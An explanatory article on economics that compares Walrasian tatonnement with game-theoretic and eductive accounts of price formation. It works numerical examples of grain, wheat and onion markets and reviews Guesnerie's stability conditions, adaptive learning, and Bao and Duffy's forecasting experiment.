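# Walrasian Price Adjustment and Strategic Order Submission: When Price Discovery Reflects Reasoning About Rivals

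## Two ways a market can find its price

Walrasian price adjustment, or tatonnement (French for "groping"), is a procedure for finding the price at which buyers want exactly as much of a good as sellers offer. Someone announces a trial price, and traders state how much they would buy or sell at it. The price rises if buyers want more than sellers offer, and falls if they want less. Nobody trades until the two amounts are equal. The French economist Léon Walras published the idea in 1874, and it is still the usual textbook account of how supply and demand determine a price.

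Tatonnement does not require traders to think about each other, but traders in real markets often try to predict what others will bid and adjust their own orders accordingly. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, describes how such reasoning might go and where it might end. Sometimes it ends at the same price that tatonnement would have found, so it is hard to tell from the price alone how a market arrived there.

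### The tatonnement rule

Excess demand is the quantity demanded minus the quantity supplied at a given price. The rule moves the price in the direction of excess demand:

new price = old price + step size × excess demand

The step size is a positive number that sets how far the price moves for each unit of excess demand. Suppose that at a price p buyers want 100 − 5p units and sellers offer 5p. The market clears at a price of 10, where both quantities are 50. If the price starts at 4 and the step size is 0.05, buyers want 80 units and sellers offer 20, so excess demand is 60 and the price rises by 3, to 7. At 7, excess demand is 65 − 35 = 30, and the price rises to 8.5. At 8.5, excess demand is 15, and the price rises to 9.25. Each adjustment halves the remaining distance to 10.

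Convergence depends on the step size. At 0.2, the price in the same market jumps from 4 to 16, where excess demand is −60, then back to 4, and keeps alternating forever. Larger steps make the swings grow. Textbooks usually avoid the problem by letting the price move continuously, as HET Website's *Walrasian Tātonnement* does. If a is the slope of demand, b the slope of supply and k the speed of adjustment, the gap between the price and its equilibrium shrinks in proportion to e^(−k(b − a)t) over time t. When demand falls and supply rises with price, b − a is positive and the gap always closes. With several goods, convergence needs further conditions, such as gross substitutes (a rise in one good's price raises excess demand for all the others).

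Walras claimed that competition in actual markets solves the same problem that the theorist solves with equations on paper. The nearest real counterpart at the time was the Paris Bourse, the stock exchange, which shares with the theory the picture of traders gathered in one place while someone calls out prices. Sources disagree about who calls them. HET Website credits Walras with the analogy of a central crier or auctioneer, whereas Verani (2004), in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of Walras's Theory of tâtonnement*, an early working draft, has the buyers and sellers calling prices themselves and treats the auctioneer as a later misreading.

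The ban on early trading has a clearer history. In 1883 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand objected that on real markets people trade while the price is still moving. Someone who buys at an early, wrong price then has different holdings and so a different demand, which makes the market-clearing price depend on the order of events. *Yet another look at Léon Walras's theory of tâtonnement* (Bridel and Huck, 2002) traces Walras's reply. In 1885 he wrote that on the theoretical market no exchange takes place until supply and demand are equal, and the 1889 edition of his main treatise, the *Éléments*, made the rule explicit. For an economy with production, he later had traders hand in tickets stating the quantities they wished to trade, which lapse if the totals do not match. Other historians read Walras as describing how capitalism works. Bridel and Huck think he put a consistent model ahead of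 realism, and the changes they document fit that reading.

Two gaps remained. First, Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1959 that if every participant takes the price as given, nobody is left to set it. Second, traders may have reason to misstate what they want. The tatonnement assumes that everyone is a price taker, meaning a trader who treats the price as unaffected by his or her own order. But a trader who understands the rule can see that asking for less than he or she wants will lower the next price. HET Website remarks that Walras does not really discuss what would stop people from doing this.

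### Orders chosen with rivals in mind

A strategic order is one that a trader chooses by considering its effect on the price and on other traders' orders. In a small invented game, two sellers bring sacks of grain to a call auction, a market that collects orders and then executes them together at one price. Each sack costs a seller 2 to bring. The price is 14 minus the total number of sacks, and each seller may bring 2, 4 or 7. The table gives one seller's profit, and the game is the same for the other seller.

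| Own order | Rival brings 2 | Rival brings 4 | Rival brings 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sacks | 16 | 12 | 6 |
| 4 sacks | 24 | 16 | 4 |
| 7 sacks | 21 | 7 | −14 |

A best reply is the action that earns a player the most, given what the others do. Here the best reply to 2 is 4, the best reply to 4 is 4, and the best reply to 7 is 2. Bringing 7 is never a best reply, since 4 earns more whatever the rival does, so a sensible seller rules it out. The cautious order, 2, makes sense only against a rival who brings 7, so a seller who is confident that the rival has also ruled out 7 has no reason to bring 2. Both then bring 4, and the price is 6.

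This procedure, called iterated elimination, removes the actions that are never sensible, then those that stop being sensible once the first batch is gone, and so on until no more can be removed. An action that survives is rationalizable, meaning that it is a best reply to some behaviour the others might reasonably choose. When only one action per player survives, as here, the game is dominance-solvable. The surviving pair is also a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's action is a best reply to the others' actions.

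A seller needs to know only their own profits to discard 7, but to discard 2 in the second round they must also know the rival's profits and know that the rival is rational. A third round would require each seller to know that the other knows this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that the depth of this knowledge must match the number of rounds, and that in a long chain even small doubts can undo the conclusion. Theorists often assume the whole chain by making rationality common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

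Even common knowledge may not determine what traders will do. Suppose two traders can do business only if both come to market in the morning or both come in the afternoon, and either time would suit them. Each trader's best reply is to come when the other does, so iterated elimination removes neither option. Each faces strategic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what the other participants will do, and more reasoning of the same kind will not resolve it. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen, in *Philosophy of Game Theory*, note that every Nash equilibrium is rationalizable, but that there are often too many rationalizable strategies for the idea to give clear advice.

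Researchers are still studying how much players must know about each other to reach an equilibrium. According to the encyclopedia, the usual argument for Nash equilibrium makes the strong assumption that each player knows what the others will choose. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) uses weaker assumptions. Players must regard as plausible only actions that are best replies to a common belief, and plausible actions must stay plausible once the players discard the implausible ones. The result covers two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Most markets are not like that, because a trade can benefit both parties, so the stronger assumptions still matter here.

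### Eductive and evolutive explanations

In *Modeling Rational Players*, Ken Binmore (1987) named two ways of explaining why people end up at an equilibrium. In an eductive explanation, the players reason their way to the equilibrium before anyone acts, by understanding the situation and working out what other rational people will do in it. In an evolutive explanation, the situation repeats, and behaviour drifts to the equilibrium over time as people adjust to what they see or successful habits spread.

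The evolutive route can work even when players know very little. The encyclopedia describes a 1993 result by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, in which players of an infinitely repeated game know only their own payoffs and how much they discount the future. They start with beliefs about their opponents' strategies, revise them after each round and play what seems best. In time their play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. Learning may take longer than the situation lasts, though, and in 1964 Lloyd Shapley produced a game in which an adjustment process never settles.

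Tatonnement moves by trial and correction, as evolutive processes do, but whoever sets the price makes the corrections and the traders learn nothing, so it fits neither label well. In *Understanding expectational coordination as a major intellectual challenge*, Guesnerie (2020) therefore distinguishes three ways a single market can reach its price. An auctioneer may find the price, the producers may deduce it by a collective thought process, or they may learn it from experience. The last is adaptive learning, in which people adjust their behaviour in response to past results without necessarily modelling anyone else's reasoning.

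### Where the two can meet and where they part

Deduction and tatonnement have similar arithmetic. Suppose the two grain sellers can bring any quantity, including fractions. The best reply to a rival's quantity q is then (12 − q)/2. Neither seller should bring more than 6, the best quantity against a rival who brings nothing. Each can therefore count on the rival bringing at most 6, which makes anything under 3 too little. If neither brings less than 3, anything over 4.5 is too much, and then anything under 3.75 is too little. Each seller's range narrows toward 4, and the range of possible prices narrows toward 6, going from 2–14 to 2–8, then 5–8, then 5–6.5.

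In the tatonnement with a step size of 0.05, an opening price between 4 and 16 leads to a second price between 7 and 13 and a third between 8.5 and 11.5. Both processes narrow the range of prices step by step, and in both a strong enough response at each step would stop the narrowing. This similarity is the best reason to expect that they might agree in general.

The steps of a tatonnement, however, take place in the market, where everyone hears each new price, while those of iterated elimination take place in the traders' heads. A trader in a tatonnement needs to know only the current price and his or her own wants, but iterated elimination requires traders to know the demand curve and one another's costs. Guesnerie (1992), in *An Exploration of the Eductive Justifications of the Rational-Expectations Hypothesis*, places the mental steps in "notional time" and contrasts a Walrasian tatonnement,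 where everyone is present, with farmers who decide alone, as if each sat in a closed room. Guesnerie admits that common knowledge of rationality is a strong collective form of rationality that goes well beyond the ordinary individual kind.

The two accounts also tend to differ over whether traders take the price as given, but a price taker can still reason hard about other people. The grain sellers know that their own sacks lower the price, so they hold back. Guesnerie's farmers are so many that no single crop moves the price, yet each still has to work out what the others will plant. When a strategic account departs from the tatonnement, the cause may therefore be the traders' power over the price or their uncertainty about one another, and these call for different remedies.

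### Three tests

Agreement between a tatonnement and a strategic account of the same market can mean three things, and it helps to test for them separately.

The price test is whether both processes settle at the same price. In the grain market they do not. Suppose each seller has 7 sacks at home and takes the price as given. At any price above 2, both would bring everything, 14 sacks in all, which is more than buyers want. Below 2, they would bring none. Only a price of 2 clears the market, and a tatonnement with small steps would reach it. Sellers who reason about each other arrive at a price of 6.

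The convergence test is whether the two processes converge under the same condition. Whether the tatonnement converges depends on the step size and the slopes of demand and supply, while deduction depends on how strongly each trader's best order responds to everyone else's. Adding a third grain seller shows the difference. As before, no seller should bring more than 6. But if the other two bring 6 each, the price falls to 2, nobody makes a profit, and the best reply is to bring nothing. Deduction therefore can't rule out any quantity from 0 to 6, and it makes no progress after the first step. The tatonnement still goes to 2 with the third seller.

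The reasoning test is whether traders actually reason as the strategic account describes. The resting price cannot show whether they do. Suppose the two grain sellers meet every week and never think about each other's motives. Each brings the quantity that would have been best against what the other brought the week before. If both start with 6, they bring 3 the next week, then 4.5, then 3.75, closing in on 4. These numbers match, in order, the limits that the deducing sellers worked out. The resting price and the condition for reaching it are also the same, yet neither seller has reasoned about the other. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, makes the general point from evolutionary game theory, which suggests that in a range of settings people do eventually play a Nash equilibrium, with no need to assume that they deduced it.

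A market can therefore converge to the predicted price whether or not its traders reason about their rivals. Early behaviour, unlike late behaviour, can help distinguish the two cases, because sellers who had reasoned this way would bring 4 sacks in the first week, before they had anything to learn from. Forecasts that traders write down before each round also help, as do experiments that change what traders know about one another while holding supply and demand fixed.

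## Farmers who must guess next season's price

Farmers decide how much to plant months before they sell the harvest. The price will depend on how much everyone plants, so each farmer has to guess what the others will do, without an auctioneer calling out trial prices. Within a single season, farmers also can't learn from experience, so if they predict the market-clearing price correctly, they do so by reasoning or by luck.

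The economist John Muth used a market like this in 1961 to introduce the rational-expectations hypothesis, which holds that people's forecasts are right on average. Muth and later economists defended the hypothesis by arguing that people benefit from forecasting correctly. Guesnerie objected in 1992 that the equilibrium price is the right forecast for a farmer only if the neighbours forecast it too. If they are about to plant too much, the right forecast is a lower price. The worry is older than Muth's hypothesis. In a 2020 survey, Guesnerie quotes a letter from the early 1900s in which the mathematician Henri Poincaré told Walras that assuming people are infinitely selfish might do as a first approximation, but that assuming they are infinitely clairvoyant was more doubtful.

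Guesnerie's 1992 model does not require farmers to forecast correctly, only that every farmer is rational and knows the demand curve and the total supply curve, and that all of this is common knowledge. An equilibrium is eductively stable if it is the only outcome that such farmers cannot rule out.

### Ceilings and floors on the price

Buyers want A − Bp units at a price of p, until the price gets so high that they want nothing. A farmer who grows q units has costs of q²/(2c), where c is larger for farmers who can expand cheaply. The last unit costs q/c, and the farmer does best by planting until that cost equals the expected price, so the crop is c times the expected price. If everyone expects p, the total crop is Cp, where C is the sum of all farmers' values of c. B measures how strongly buyers respond to the price, and C measures how strongly farmers respond to the price they expect.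 The market clears at the price everyone expected when that price is A/(B + C). Guesnerie assumes a continuum of farmers, meaning infinitely many who are each infinitely small.

A wheat market with A = 120, B = 2 and C = 1 clears at a price of 40. Buyers want nothing above a price of 60, so no farmer expects more than 60, and the total crop will be at most 60. Buyers will take a crop of 60 at a price of 30, so the price can't fall below 30. Every farmer can work this out, so nobody will plant for a price under 30. The crop will then be at least 30 and the price at most 45. A crop of at most 45 puts the price at 37.5 or more, and a crop of at least 37.5 puts it at 41.25 or less. Further rounds bring both bounds closer to 40. Guesnerie describes the rounds as alternating pessimism and optimism, because a lower expected price reduces planting, which raises the price.

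An onion market with the same buyers but C = 4 clears at 20. Again no farmer expects more than 60. But if farmers expected 60, they would plant 240 units, twice what buyers would take for free, so the price could be 0. If they expected 0, they would plant nothing, and the price would rise back to 60. This reasoning therefore cannot rule out any price from 0 to 60.

The beliefs that support a price far from 20 can be rational, because each rests on another belief that a rational person could hold. A farmer who expects 60 thinks that the others will plant nothing. The others might plant nothing because they expect a price of 0, and they might expect 0 because they think everyone else will plant at least 120 units, as farmers who expected a price of 30 or more would. If all the farmers expect 15, they plant 60 units and the price turns out to be 30, so they have all guessed wrong without making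 an error of logic.

One rule produces all of these bounds. If farmers expect p, they grow Cp, and buyers take that crop at a price of (A − Cp)/B. Economists call it the cobweb map because the path between the supply and demand curves looks like a web on a graph. Each use of the map multiplies the gap between the price and its equilibrium by −C/B. In the wheat market the gap halves and changes sign each time, from 20 above to 10 below, then 5 above. In the onion market it would double each time. If C equals B, the gap never changes size. The reasoning therefore converges to the equilibrium only if C is smaller than B.

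The condition makes economic sense because a large error about the crop moves the price only a little when buyers respond strongly to the price, and farmers can easily predict each other's crops when farmers respond weakly. The model shows that neither response has to be extreme. Guesnerie also suggests that markets for speculative assets may behave more like the onion market. Holders of an asset with close substitutes may rush to sell it once its expected price crosses a critical level, which may be part of why such markets are hard to predict.

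### The farmers' step and the auctioneer's

The tatonnement rule from the previous section moves the price by a step size s times excess demand, which here is A − Bp − Cp. If s equals 1/B, the new price is

p + (A − Bp − Cp)/B = (A − Cp)/B,

which is the cobweb map. With linear demand, then, the farmers' reasoning follows the same path as a tatonnement with a step size of exactly 1/B.

An auctioneer can choose a different step. Each adjustment with step s multiplies the gap to equilibrium by 1 − s(B + C), so the price converges for any step below 2/(B + C). The farmers' step of 1/B is below this limit only when C is smaller than B, which gives Guesnerie's condition. Both markets in the table start from a price of 60, and prices are kept from going below zero.

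| | Wheat (C = 1, clears at 40) | Onions (C = 4, clears at 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the step size | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Tatonnement with step 0.1 | 60, 54, 49.8, 46.86 | 60, 36, 26.4, 22.56 |
| Farmers' reasoning (step 0.5) | 60, 30, 45, 37.5 | 60, 0, 60, 0 |

In the wheat market, the farmers get close to a price of 40 faster than this cautious auctioneer does. In the onion market, the auctioneer reaches 20, but the farmers make no progress toward it.

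The farmers can't fix this by reasoning in smaller steps. In each round, they work out what the price would be if everyone acted on the most extreme forecast still possible, and the slope of demand alone determines the result. A farmer who thinks an onion price of 0 is unlikely still has to consider it if he or she can't rule it out. The auctioneer's task is easier because nobody has planted yet. After moving the price from 60 to 36, he or she can ask the farmers again how much they would grow.

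In the 1992 paper, Guesnerie claims a "very close connection" between the mental process and the cobweb tatonnement. The claim is correct, but it concerns the market with one good and a cobweb in which farmers always expect last season's price and the market swings from glut to shortage. It does not cover Walras's auctioneer, whom the paper treats separately. Where the farmers' reasoning converges, the auctioneer's tatonnement also converges if its step is small enough, but the tatonnement can converge where the reasoning does not.

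Both processes have the same target price because the model has a continuum of farmers. Unlike the two grain sellers in the previous section, Guesnerie's farmers cannot individually move the price, so they have no reason to hold back supply. If their reasoning settles on any price, it settles on the competitive one. Guesnerie warns in a note against reading the model as the limit of an industry with more and more firms if each firm could still produce a noticeable share of the total. With a finite number of firms, market power returns and the condition for successful reasoning changes.

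The other idealisation is that everybody knows the curves and knows that everybody knows them. Guesnerie accepts that real reasoning will stop early, and thinks one, two or three steps might be a fair approximation. In the wheat market, three rounds after the opening ceiling would still narrow the possible prices to between 37.5 and 45. Guesnerie's survey also reports a result by Gabriel Desgranges and Stéphane Gauthier (2013) in which nobody is sure how sensitive the market is. News about this that reaches many farmers but not all can destabilise a market that was stable when none of them knew.

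### Price guarantees, curved demand and bad weather

The reasoning about wheat could start because everyone knew that buyers would pay at most 60. Many demand curves have no such limit. Suppose that buyers want 1,000 units divided by the square of the price, and that farmers grow as many units as the price they expect. The market clears at a price of 10. But some buyers remain however high the price goes, so a farmer can't rule out any price and the reasoning can't start.

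An outside promise can start this reasoning. Guesnerie calls a floor or ceiling credible if, when the farmers decide, it is common knowledge that everybody believes the price will respect it. Suppose a government credibly promises to keep the price below 1,000, a hundred times its equilibrium level. Farmers will then grow less than 1,000 units, so the price will be above 1. Repeating the reasoning puts the price below 31.6, then above 5.6, below 13.3 and above 8.7, and the bounds keep closing in on 10, even though the original ceiling looked useless. Guesnerie compares the government to the missionary in a well-known logic puzzle, who tells the villagers nothing new but starts a chain of deductions by speaking publicly, because everyone then knows that everyone has heard him.

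When demand and supply are curved, the condition is that supply responds less than demand to a small price change at the equilibrium. If it does, a credible floor or ceiling close enough to the equilibrium price will lead farmers' reasoning to that price. Either bound is enough, because each implies the other. If supply responds more than demand, no floor or ceiling works, short of fixing the price. In the onion market, a credible ceiling of 25 limits the crop to 100, which puts the price at 10 or more. But a price of at least 10 implies only a price of at most 40, which farmers already knew, so they cannot rule out any price from 10 to 25.

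Guesnerie then adds random shocks that average out to zero, such as weather that affects the harvest. Farmers care only about the average price they expect, so the cobweb map now governs the bounds on that average and the condition stays the same. Without shocks, a price floor that succeeds in guiding everyone's beliefs costs the government nothing, because the price settles above it. With shocks, the price sometimes hits the floor anyway and the government has to buy. A floor on its own would also raise the average price and lead farmers to plant more, so Guesnerie pairs it with a ceiling that cancels this effect. The pair also makes the bounds close faster, because the floor slightly raises the lower bound set in one round and the ceiling lowers the upper bound set in the next. Farmers who dislike risk would have the opposite effect, and Guesnerie leaves that case open.

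### Planting in turn, and planting more than one crop

Some regions can grow both winter and spring wheat. Suppose half the farmers plant first and the other half see how much was planted before deciding. Guesnerie shows in the 1992 paper that supply may then respond up to twice as strongly as demand before the reasoning fails.

A market with A = 120, B = 2 and C = 3 clears at a price of 24. If everyone plants at once, farmers cannot work out this price by reasoning about one another, because C is larger than B. If they plant in two halves, the late group knows the early crop, so only its own half of supply is uncertain. That half responds to price with a strength of 1.5, which is smaller than B, so the late farmers can work out the price. The early farmers know this and can predict how the late group will react to any early crop. Their successive bounds on the price are 60, 8.6, 30.6, 21.2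 and 25.2, and they converge on 24.

Guesnerie conjectured in 1992 that T planting dates would relax the condition to C < TB, and states it in that form in the 2020 survey. Under this condition, the onion market would need three dates. Farmers who see what others have already planted know part of the total supply instead of having to guess it, which partly replaces the auctioneer.

A choice between crops makes the reasoning harder. Suppose that farmers can grow barley or oats, and that demand for each crop falls by 2 units when its price rises by 1. When farmers expect the price of one crop to rise by 1, they grow 1.5 units more of it and 1 unit less of the other. Each crop alone would pass the test, since 1.5 is smaller than 2. But suppose that farmers expect barley to sell for 1 above its equilibrium price and oats for 1 below. They grow 1.5 more units of barley because of its higher expected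 price, and another 1 because of the lower expected price of oats. The extra 2.5 units push the barley price 1.25 below equilibrium, which is a larger error than the original 1. By Guesnerie's condition, farmers can reason their way to equilibrium only if the cross-effect is below 0.5, and here it is 1.

These two crops are gross substitutes, so an auctioneer who adjusts both prices by tatonnement will still reach the equilibrium with any step below 0.44. The farmers' step is still 0.5, which is above that limit.

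The same thing happens when buyers rather than farmers switch between goods. The condition is harder to meet when the goods are closer substitutes, so an industry with more varied products is easier to predict. Guesnerie's survey describes other cases in which connecting markets has both benefits and drawbacks. Two regions that would each reach their equilibrium by reasoning can lose that ability when they open to trade between them, even though both gain from the trade. A futures market, where traders agree today on a price for later delivery, can make next year's wheat price vary less but make the equilibrium harder to deduce.

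### Learning from past prices instead

Many economists who study expectations would rather let the seasons repeat and ask whether farmers reach the equilibrium by adaptive learning. A simple rule of this kind, which Guesnerie also uses, moves the old forecast part of the way toward the latest price:

new forecast = old forecast + a × (latest price − old forecast)

Here a is a weight between 0 and 1. With a = 1, farmers always expect last season's price, and their forecasts follow the cobweb map. With a smaller weight, as long as prices stay above zero, their forecasts move like an auctioneer's prices in a tatonnement with a step size of a/B. If onion farmers start by expecting 28 and use a weight of 0.2, their forecasts run 28, 23.2 and 21.28, while the price runs 4, 13.6 and 17.44. Both are converging to 20, even though reasoning about rivals does not lead farmers to that price in this market.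 Here the rule converges from nearby forecasts for any weight below two-thirds.

Guesnerie proved in 1992 that, given a credible ceiling, the equilibrium is eductively stable exactly when learning that starts from that ceiling converges for every possible weight. Learning therefore converges whenever reasoning leads farmers to the equilibrium, but with some weights it can also converge when reasoning does not.

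George Evans, a leading researcher on adaptive learning, calls the conditions for eductive learning "somewhat stricter" than those for adaptive learning across three economic models in *Expectations in Macroeconomics Adaptive versus Eductive Learning* (2001). For the farmers the difference is large. The condition that Evans (2011) gives in *Adaptive Learning* for people who estimate prices statistically from past data is, in a single market, that the slope of the cobweb map is below 1. That slope is −C/B, which is always negative, so every market with ordinary supply and demand curves meets this condition. This is because someone who averages all past prices gives each new one less weight than the last, and the weight eventually falls below the market's limit, which is two-thirds for onions and much lower for a market that reacts more strongly.

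On this view, stability under adaptive learning is a weaker test of an equilibrium, but a sufficient one. *Learning as a rational foundation for macroeconomics and finance* (Evans and Honkapohja, 2011) uses it to check whether an equilibrium is stable and to choose among equilibria when a model has several. *Theories of Learning and Economic Policy* (Evans, 2021) argues that rational expectations require unrealistic rationality and do not explain how people would come to coordinate, and that theories of learning address both problems.

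Guesnerie answers that the theory doesn't determine the weight, so an economist can be sure that learning will converge only if it converges for every weight, which is the eductive condition again. Guesnerie (2008), in *Macroeconomic and monetary policies from the "eductive" viewpoint*, also gives a version of the test that doesn't require long chains of reasoning. An equilibrium passes if there is some range around it such that, when everyone expects the price to fall within that range, it does. If all wheat farmers expect a price between 35 and 45, the price will be between 37.5 and 42.5, so their belief is correct. If all onion farmers expect a price between 15 and 25, it may land anywhere from 10 to 30.

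The strength of this answer depends on the market. The onion price fails to settle only if farmers put more than two-thirds of the weight on the latest price. That would be strange in a stable market but more reasonable after a war or a new trade law, when old prices are a poor guide. Learning also takes several seasons, whatever the weight, so only the eductive test is useful for the first harvest after such a change.

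*A Unified Model of Learning to Forecast* (Evans, Gibbs and McGough, 2024) combines learning and reasoning. In its model, people know how the market works but not what others expect. The simplest forecasters learn from past prices. Those who reason one step further forecast the price that would result if everyone else were a simple forecaster, those who reason two steps further assume everyone else reasons one step, and so on. After each season, people move toward the depth of reasoning that would have forecast best. Each step applies the cobweb map once more. If simple wheat farmers expect 30, deeper reasoners expect 45, then 37.5, then 41.25, and each further step brings the forecast closer to 40. If simple onion farmers expect 25, the next two depths expect 10 and 40, and each further step takes the forecast further from 20. When C is smaller than B, learning and reasoning reinforce each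 other and the market converges. When C is larger, they can work against each other, and the price may settle, diverge or cycle around a wrong value. Experimenters have since put people in the farmers' place to see which kind of reasoning they use.

### Economies whose members plan far ahead

Guesnerie's question applies to any model in which people act on forecasts and their actions affect whether those forecasts come true. Desgranges (2014), in *Coordination of Expectations*, finds that, across the models it reviews, an equilibrium is stable when the actual outcome is not very sensitive to what people expect.

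Macroeconomic links can lower that sensitivity. Guesnerie's 2020 survey describes an economy in which firms hire workers in one period at a fixed wage and sell their output in the next. Firms that expect a high price produce more and pay out more income, and people spend part of it on the firms' goods. The price therefore falls less than in the farmers' market. The sensitivity is the ratio of the supply response to the demand response, multiplied by the share of extra income that people do not spend. If the ratio is 2, as for onions, and people spend 60% of extra income, the sensitivity is 0.8 and the reasoning succeeds.

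The situation is different when people plan far ahead. Evans, Guesnerie and McGough (2014), in *Eductive Stability in Real Business Cycle Models*, study a standard model of the whole economy in which households live forever and choose each period how much to consume and how much to save as capital. They leave out random shocks, which should make coordination easier. The equilibrium capital stock is constant. The three economists suppose it is common knowledge that capital will always stay within a narrow band around that level, and ask whether households can deduce the equilibrium from this.

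Households face the farmers' problem in another form. A household that expects plentiful capital expects low interest rates, so it saves less, and if all households do so, capital becomes scarce. Evans and colleagues measure the strength of this reaction by how far next period's capital falls for each extra unit of future capital that households expect. If the number is below 1, capital stays inside the band for the first period. In their example, capital earns a third of output, the interest rate is 5% and a tenth of capital wears out each period. The number is then below 1 if households dislike uneven consumption strongly enough, and it is about 0.5 for plausible tastes.

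A household's error accumulates, unlike a farmer's. Suppose that the number is 0.5 and that households expect capital to sit at the top of the band for ten periods and then return to normal. They save a little less in each of those periods. By the formula that Evans and colleagues derive, they plan to end up with capital about 1.14 times as far below equilibrium as they expected it to be above, which is outside the band. If households react less, a long enough run of expected deviations still takes their planned capital outside the band. Narrowing the band over time doesn't prevent this. The equilibrium is therefore never eductively stable under the standard assumptions about households' tastes and the economy's technology.

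*Eductive Stability in Real Business Cycle Models* (*Economic Journal*, 2019) concludes that people must be learning as they go. If the reaction number is below 2, households who adjust a forecast of future capital eventually reach the equilibrium, whatever weight they give to new observations. But a small weight, which solved the onion farmers' problem, here makes capital first drift out of the band in a long swing, contradicting the households' initial beliefs. The result is strong evidence against assuming that households jump straight to the equilibrium, but weaker evidence that real economies are unstable, since even a large swing can end where the standard model predicts.

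Central banks face a related problem when they try to steer inflation. Many economists advise them to raise interest rates by more than one point for each extra point of inflation, as the Taylor rule prescribes. In a simple monetary economy where people live for two periods, this is enough to make the inflation target eductively stable. If people live forever, Guesnerie finds that the response can also be too strong. It must exceed 1 plus the real interest rate but stay below roughly 1 plus twice that rate. With a real rate of 2% per period, the response must lie between 1.02 and about 1.04, well below the 1.5 that John Taylor proposed in 1993. The model has no production or investment, so these numbers are less a guide to policy than a warning that a strong response may fail to stabilize inflation when households are long-lived.

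Evans, Gibbs and McGough apply their model of mixed reasoning to forward guidance, a central bank's promise about future interest rates. Under rational expectations, such promises have implausibly large effects because everyone immediately works out how everyone else will respond. When people instead learn from experience and keep the depth of reasoning that has worked best for them, they tend to stay with shallow reasoning, and the promises have much smaller effects.

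## A forecasting experiment that separates reasoning from trial and error

Adaptive learning should bring farmers to the market-clearing price in markets where eductive reasoning cannot. Bao and Duffy (2016), in *Adaptive versus eductive learning*, used this difference to test which kind of learning people rely on. They gave 176 people at the University of Amsterdam the farmers' problem, told them how their forecasts would determine the price, and had them repeat it for 50 periods.

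In a learning-to-forecast experiment, participants predict a price, a computer calculates the price that results from their predictions, and the experimenter pays them for accuracy. *Minimizing Errors or Surprises?* (2024) describes a typical market as 6 to 10 people forecasting for 40 to 65 periods. Most earlier experiments gave participants only a rough idea of how the market worked, which made deduction impossible. Bao and Duffy kept the exact rule that determined the price at the top of the screen.

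### The farm advisers

Each participant advised a farm that needed a price forecast to decide how much to grow. The rule was

price = 60 + α × average forecast + noise,

and the price could not fall below zero. The noise was usually within 1 or 2 of zero. The negative number α is the slope of the cobweb map from the previous section, −C/B. With α = −0.5 the market is the wheat market, which clears at 40, and with α = −2 it is the onion market, which clears at 20. Bao and Duffy also ran markets with α = −0.9, which clear at about 31.6, and with α = −4, which clear at 12. In 53 markets one person forecast alone, and in the other 41 the computer averaged the forecasts of three people.

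A perfect forecast earned 50 cents, and a forecast that missed by more than 7 earned nothing. Participants could take as long as they liked. The price could hardly exceed 60, but the computer accepted forecasts up to 100 because a limit of 60 would have revealed the first step of the reasoning.

### What each theory predicts

People who forecast the average of all past prices should reach equilibrium at every value of α that Bao and Duffy used. Even at α = −4, without noise, their forecasts reach the equilibrium of 12 by the sixth period wherever they start, although the error grows at first. For example, if everyone starts with a forecast of 12.5, the first price is 10, and later forecasts are 10, 15, 10, 12.5 and 12.

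People who reason eductively should be at the equilibrium from the first period, if their reasoning gets there at all. A lone forecaster can solve the equation x = 60 + αx and has nobody else to worry about. For a group, the result depends on its size. Suppose that N people forecast and that the others' forecasts average m. One person's forecast x will be exactly right if

x = 60 + α × (x + (N − 1)m)/N,

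which gives

x = (60N + α(N − 1)m)/(N − α).

When m rises by 1, the best forecast therefore changes by α(N − 1)/(N − α). Successive bounds close in on the equilibrium only if this number lies between −1 and 1. For groups of three or more, that means

−N/(N − 2) < α < 1.

Bao and Duffy take this condition from Gaballo's (2013) *Eductive learning and the rationalizability of oligopoly games*, which extended Guesnerie's analysis to producers large enough to affect the price. Gaballo (2014) points out in *Sequential Coordination, Higher-Order Belief Dynamics and the E-stability principle* that as N grows without limit, the lower bound rises to −1, which is Guesnerie's condition for a crowd. For three people the bound is −3. The bound is lower for small groups because each person's forecast is part of the average. Someone who thinks the others are forecasting too high expects a low price, but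 their own low forecast will push the price back up, so their best forecast does not have to move as far.

The condition also explains why the reasoning in the first section stopped once there was a third grain seller. Each seller's best number of sacks to bring is the price minus 2, so with three sellers α is −3, exactly on the boundary. Battigalli's (2023) lecture slides, *Rationalizability*, show that the reasoning stops in the same way with any larger number of firms.

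Groups of three at α = −4 are therefore the only markets for which the two theories make different predictions about convergence. Bao and Duffy added the α = −4 markets on a referee's recommendation. Their earlier draft, *Adaptive vs. Eductive Learning* (2014), called adaptive learning the better predictor of whether a market converges, a claim the published abstract omits.

### What the markets did

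Bao and Duffy counted a market as converged from the first period after which the average forecast stayed within 3 of the equilibrium until the end. The averages in the table count markets that never converged as taking 51 periods.

| α | Forecasters | Markets | Converged | Converged from period 1 | Average periods to converge | Average time on first forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 14 | 14 | 3 | 4.4 | 53 s |
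| −0.5 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2.1 | 55 s |
| −0.9 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 5 | 8.2 | 50 s |
| −0.9 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 7.1 | 62 s |
| −2 | 1 | 13 | 13 | 4 | 8.8 | 104 s |
| −2 | 3 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 17.3 | 98 s |
| −4 | 1 | 14 | 14 | 1 | 5.5 | 149 s |
| −4 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 40.9 | 89 s |

The only markets that failed to converge were groups of three at α = −4, as Gaballo's condition predicts. A confusing price rule or the difficulty of finding an equilibrium as low as 12 can't explain these failures, because all 14 markets with a single forecaster at α = −4 converged, 12 of them within five periods. People forecasting alone earned 21.8 euros on average out of a possible 25, compared with 12.6 euros for people in groups with the same α.

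But a lone forecaster also has an easier search, because the price responds only to that person's forecast and a little noise. The comparison therefore shows that other people make the problem harder, but not whether the difficulty comes from reasoning about what they will do or from learning from prices they help to move.

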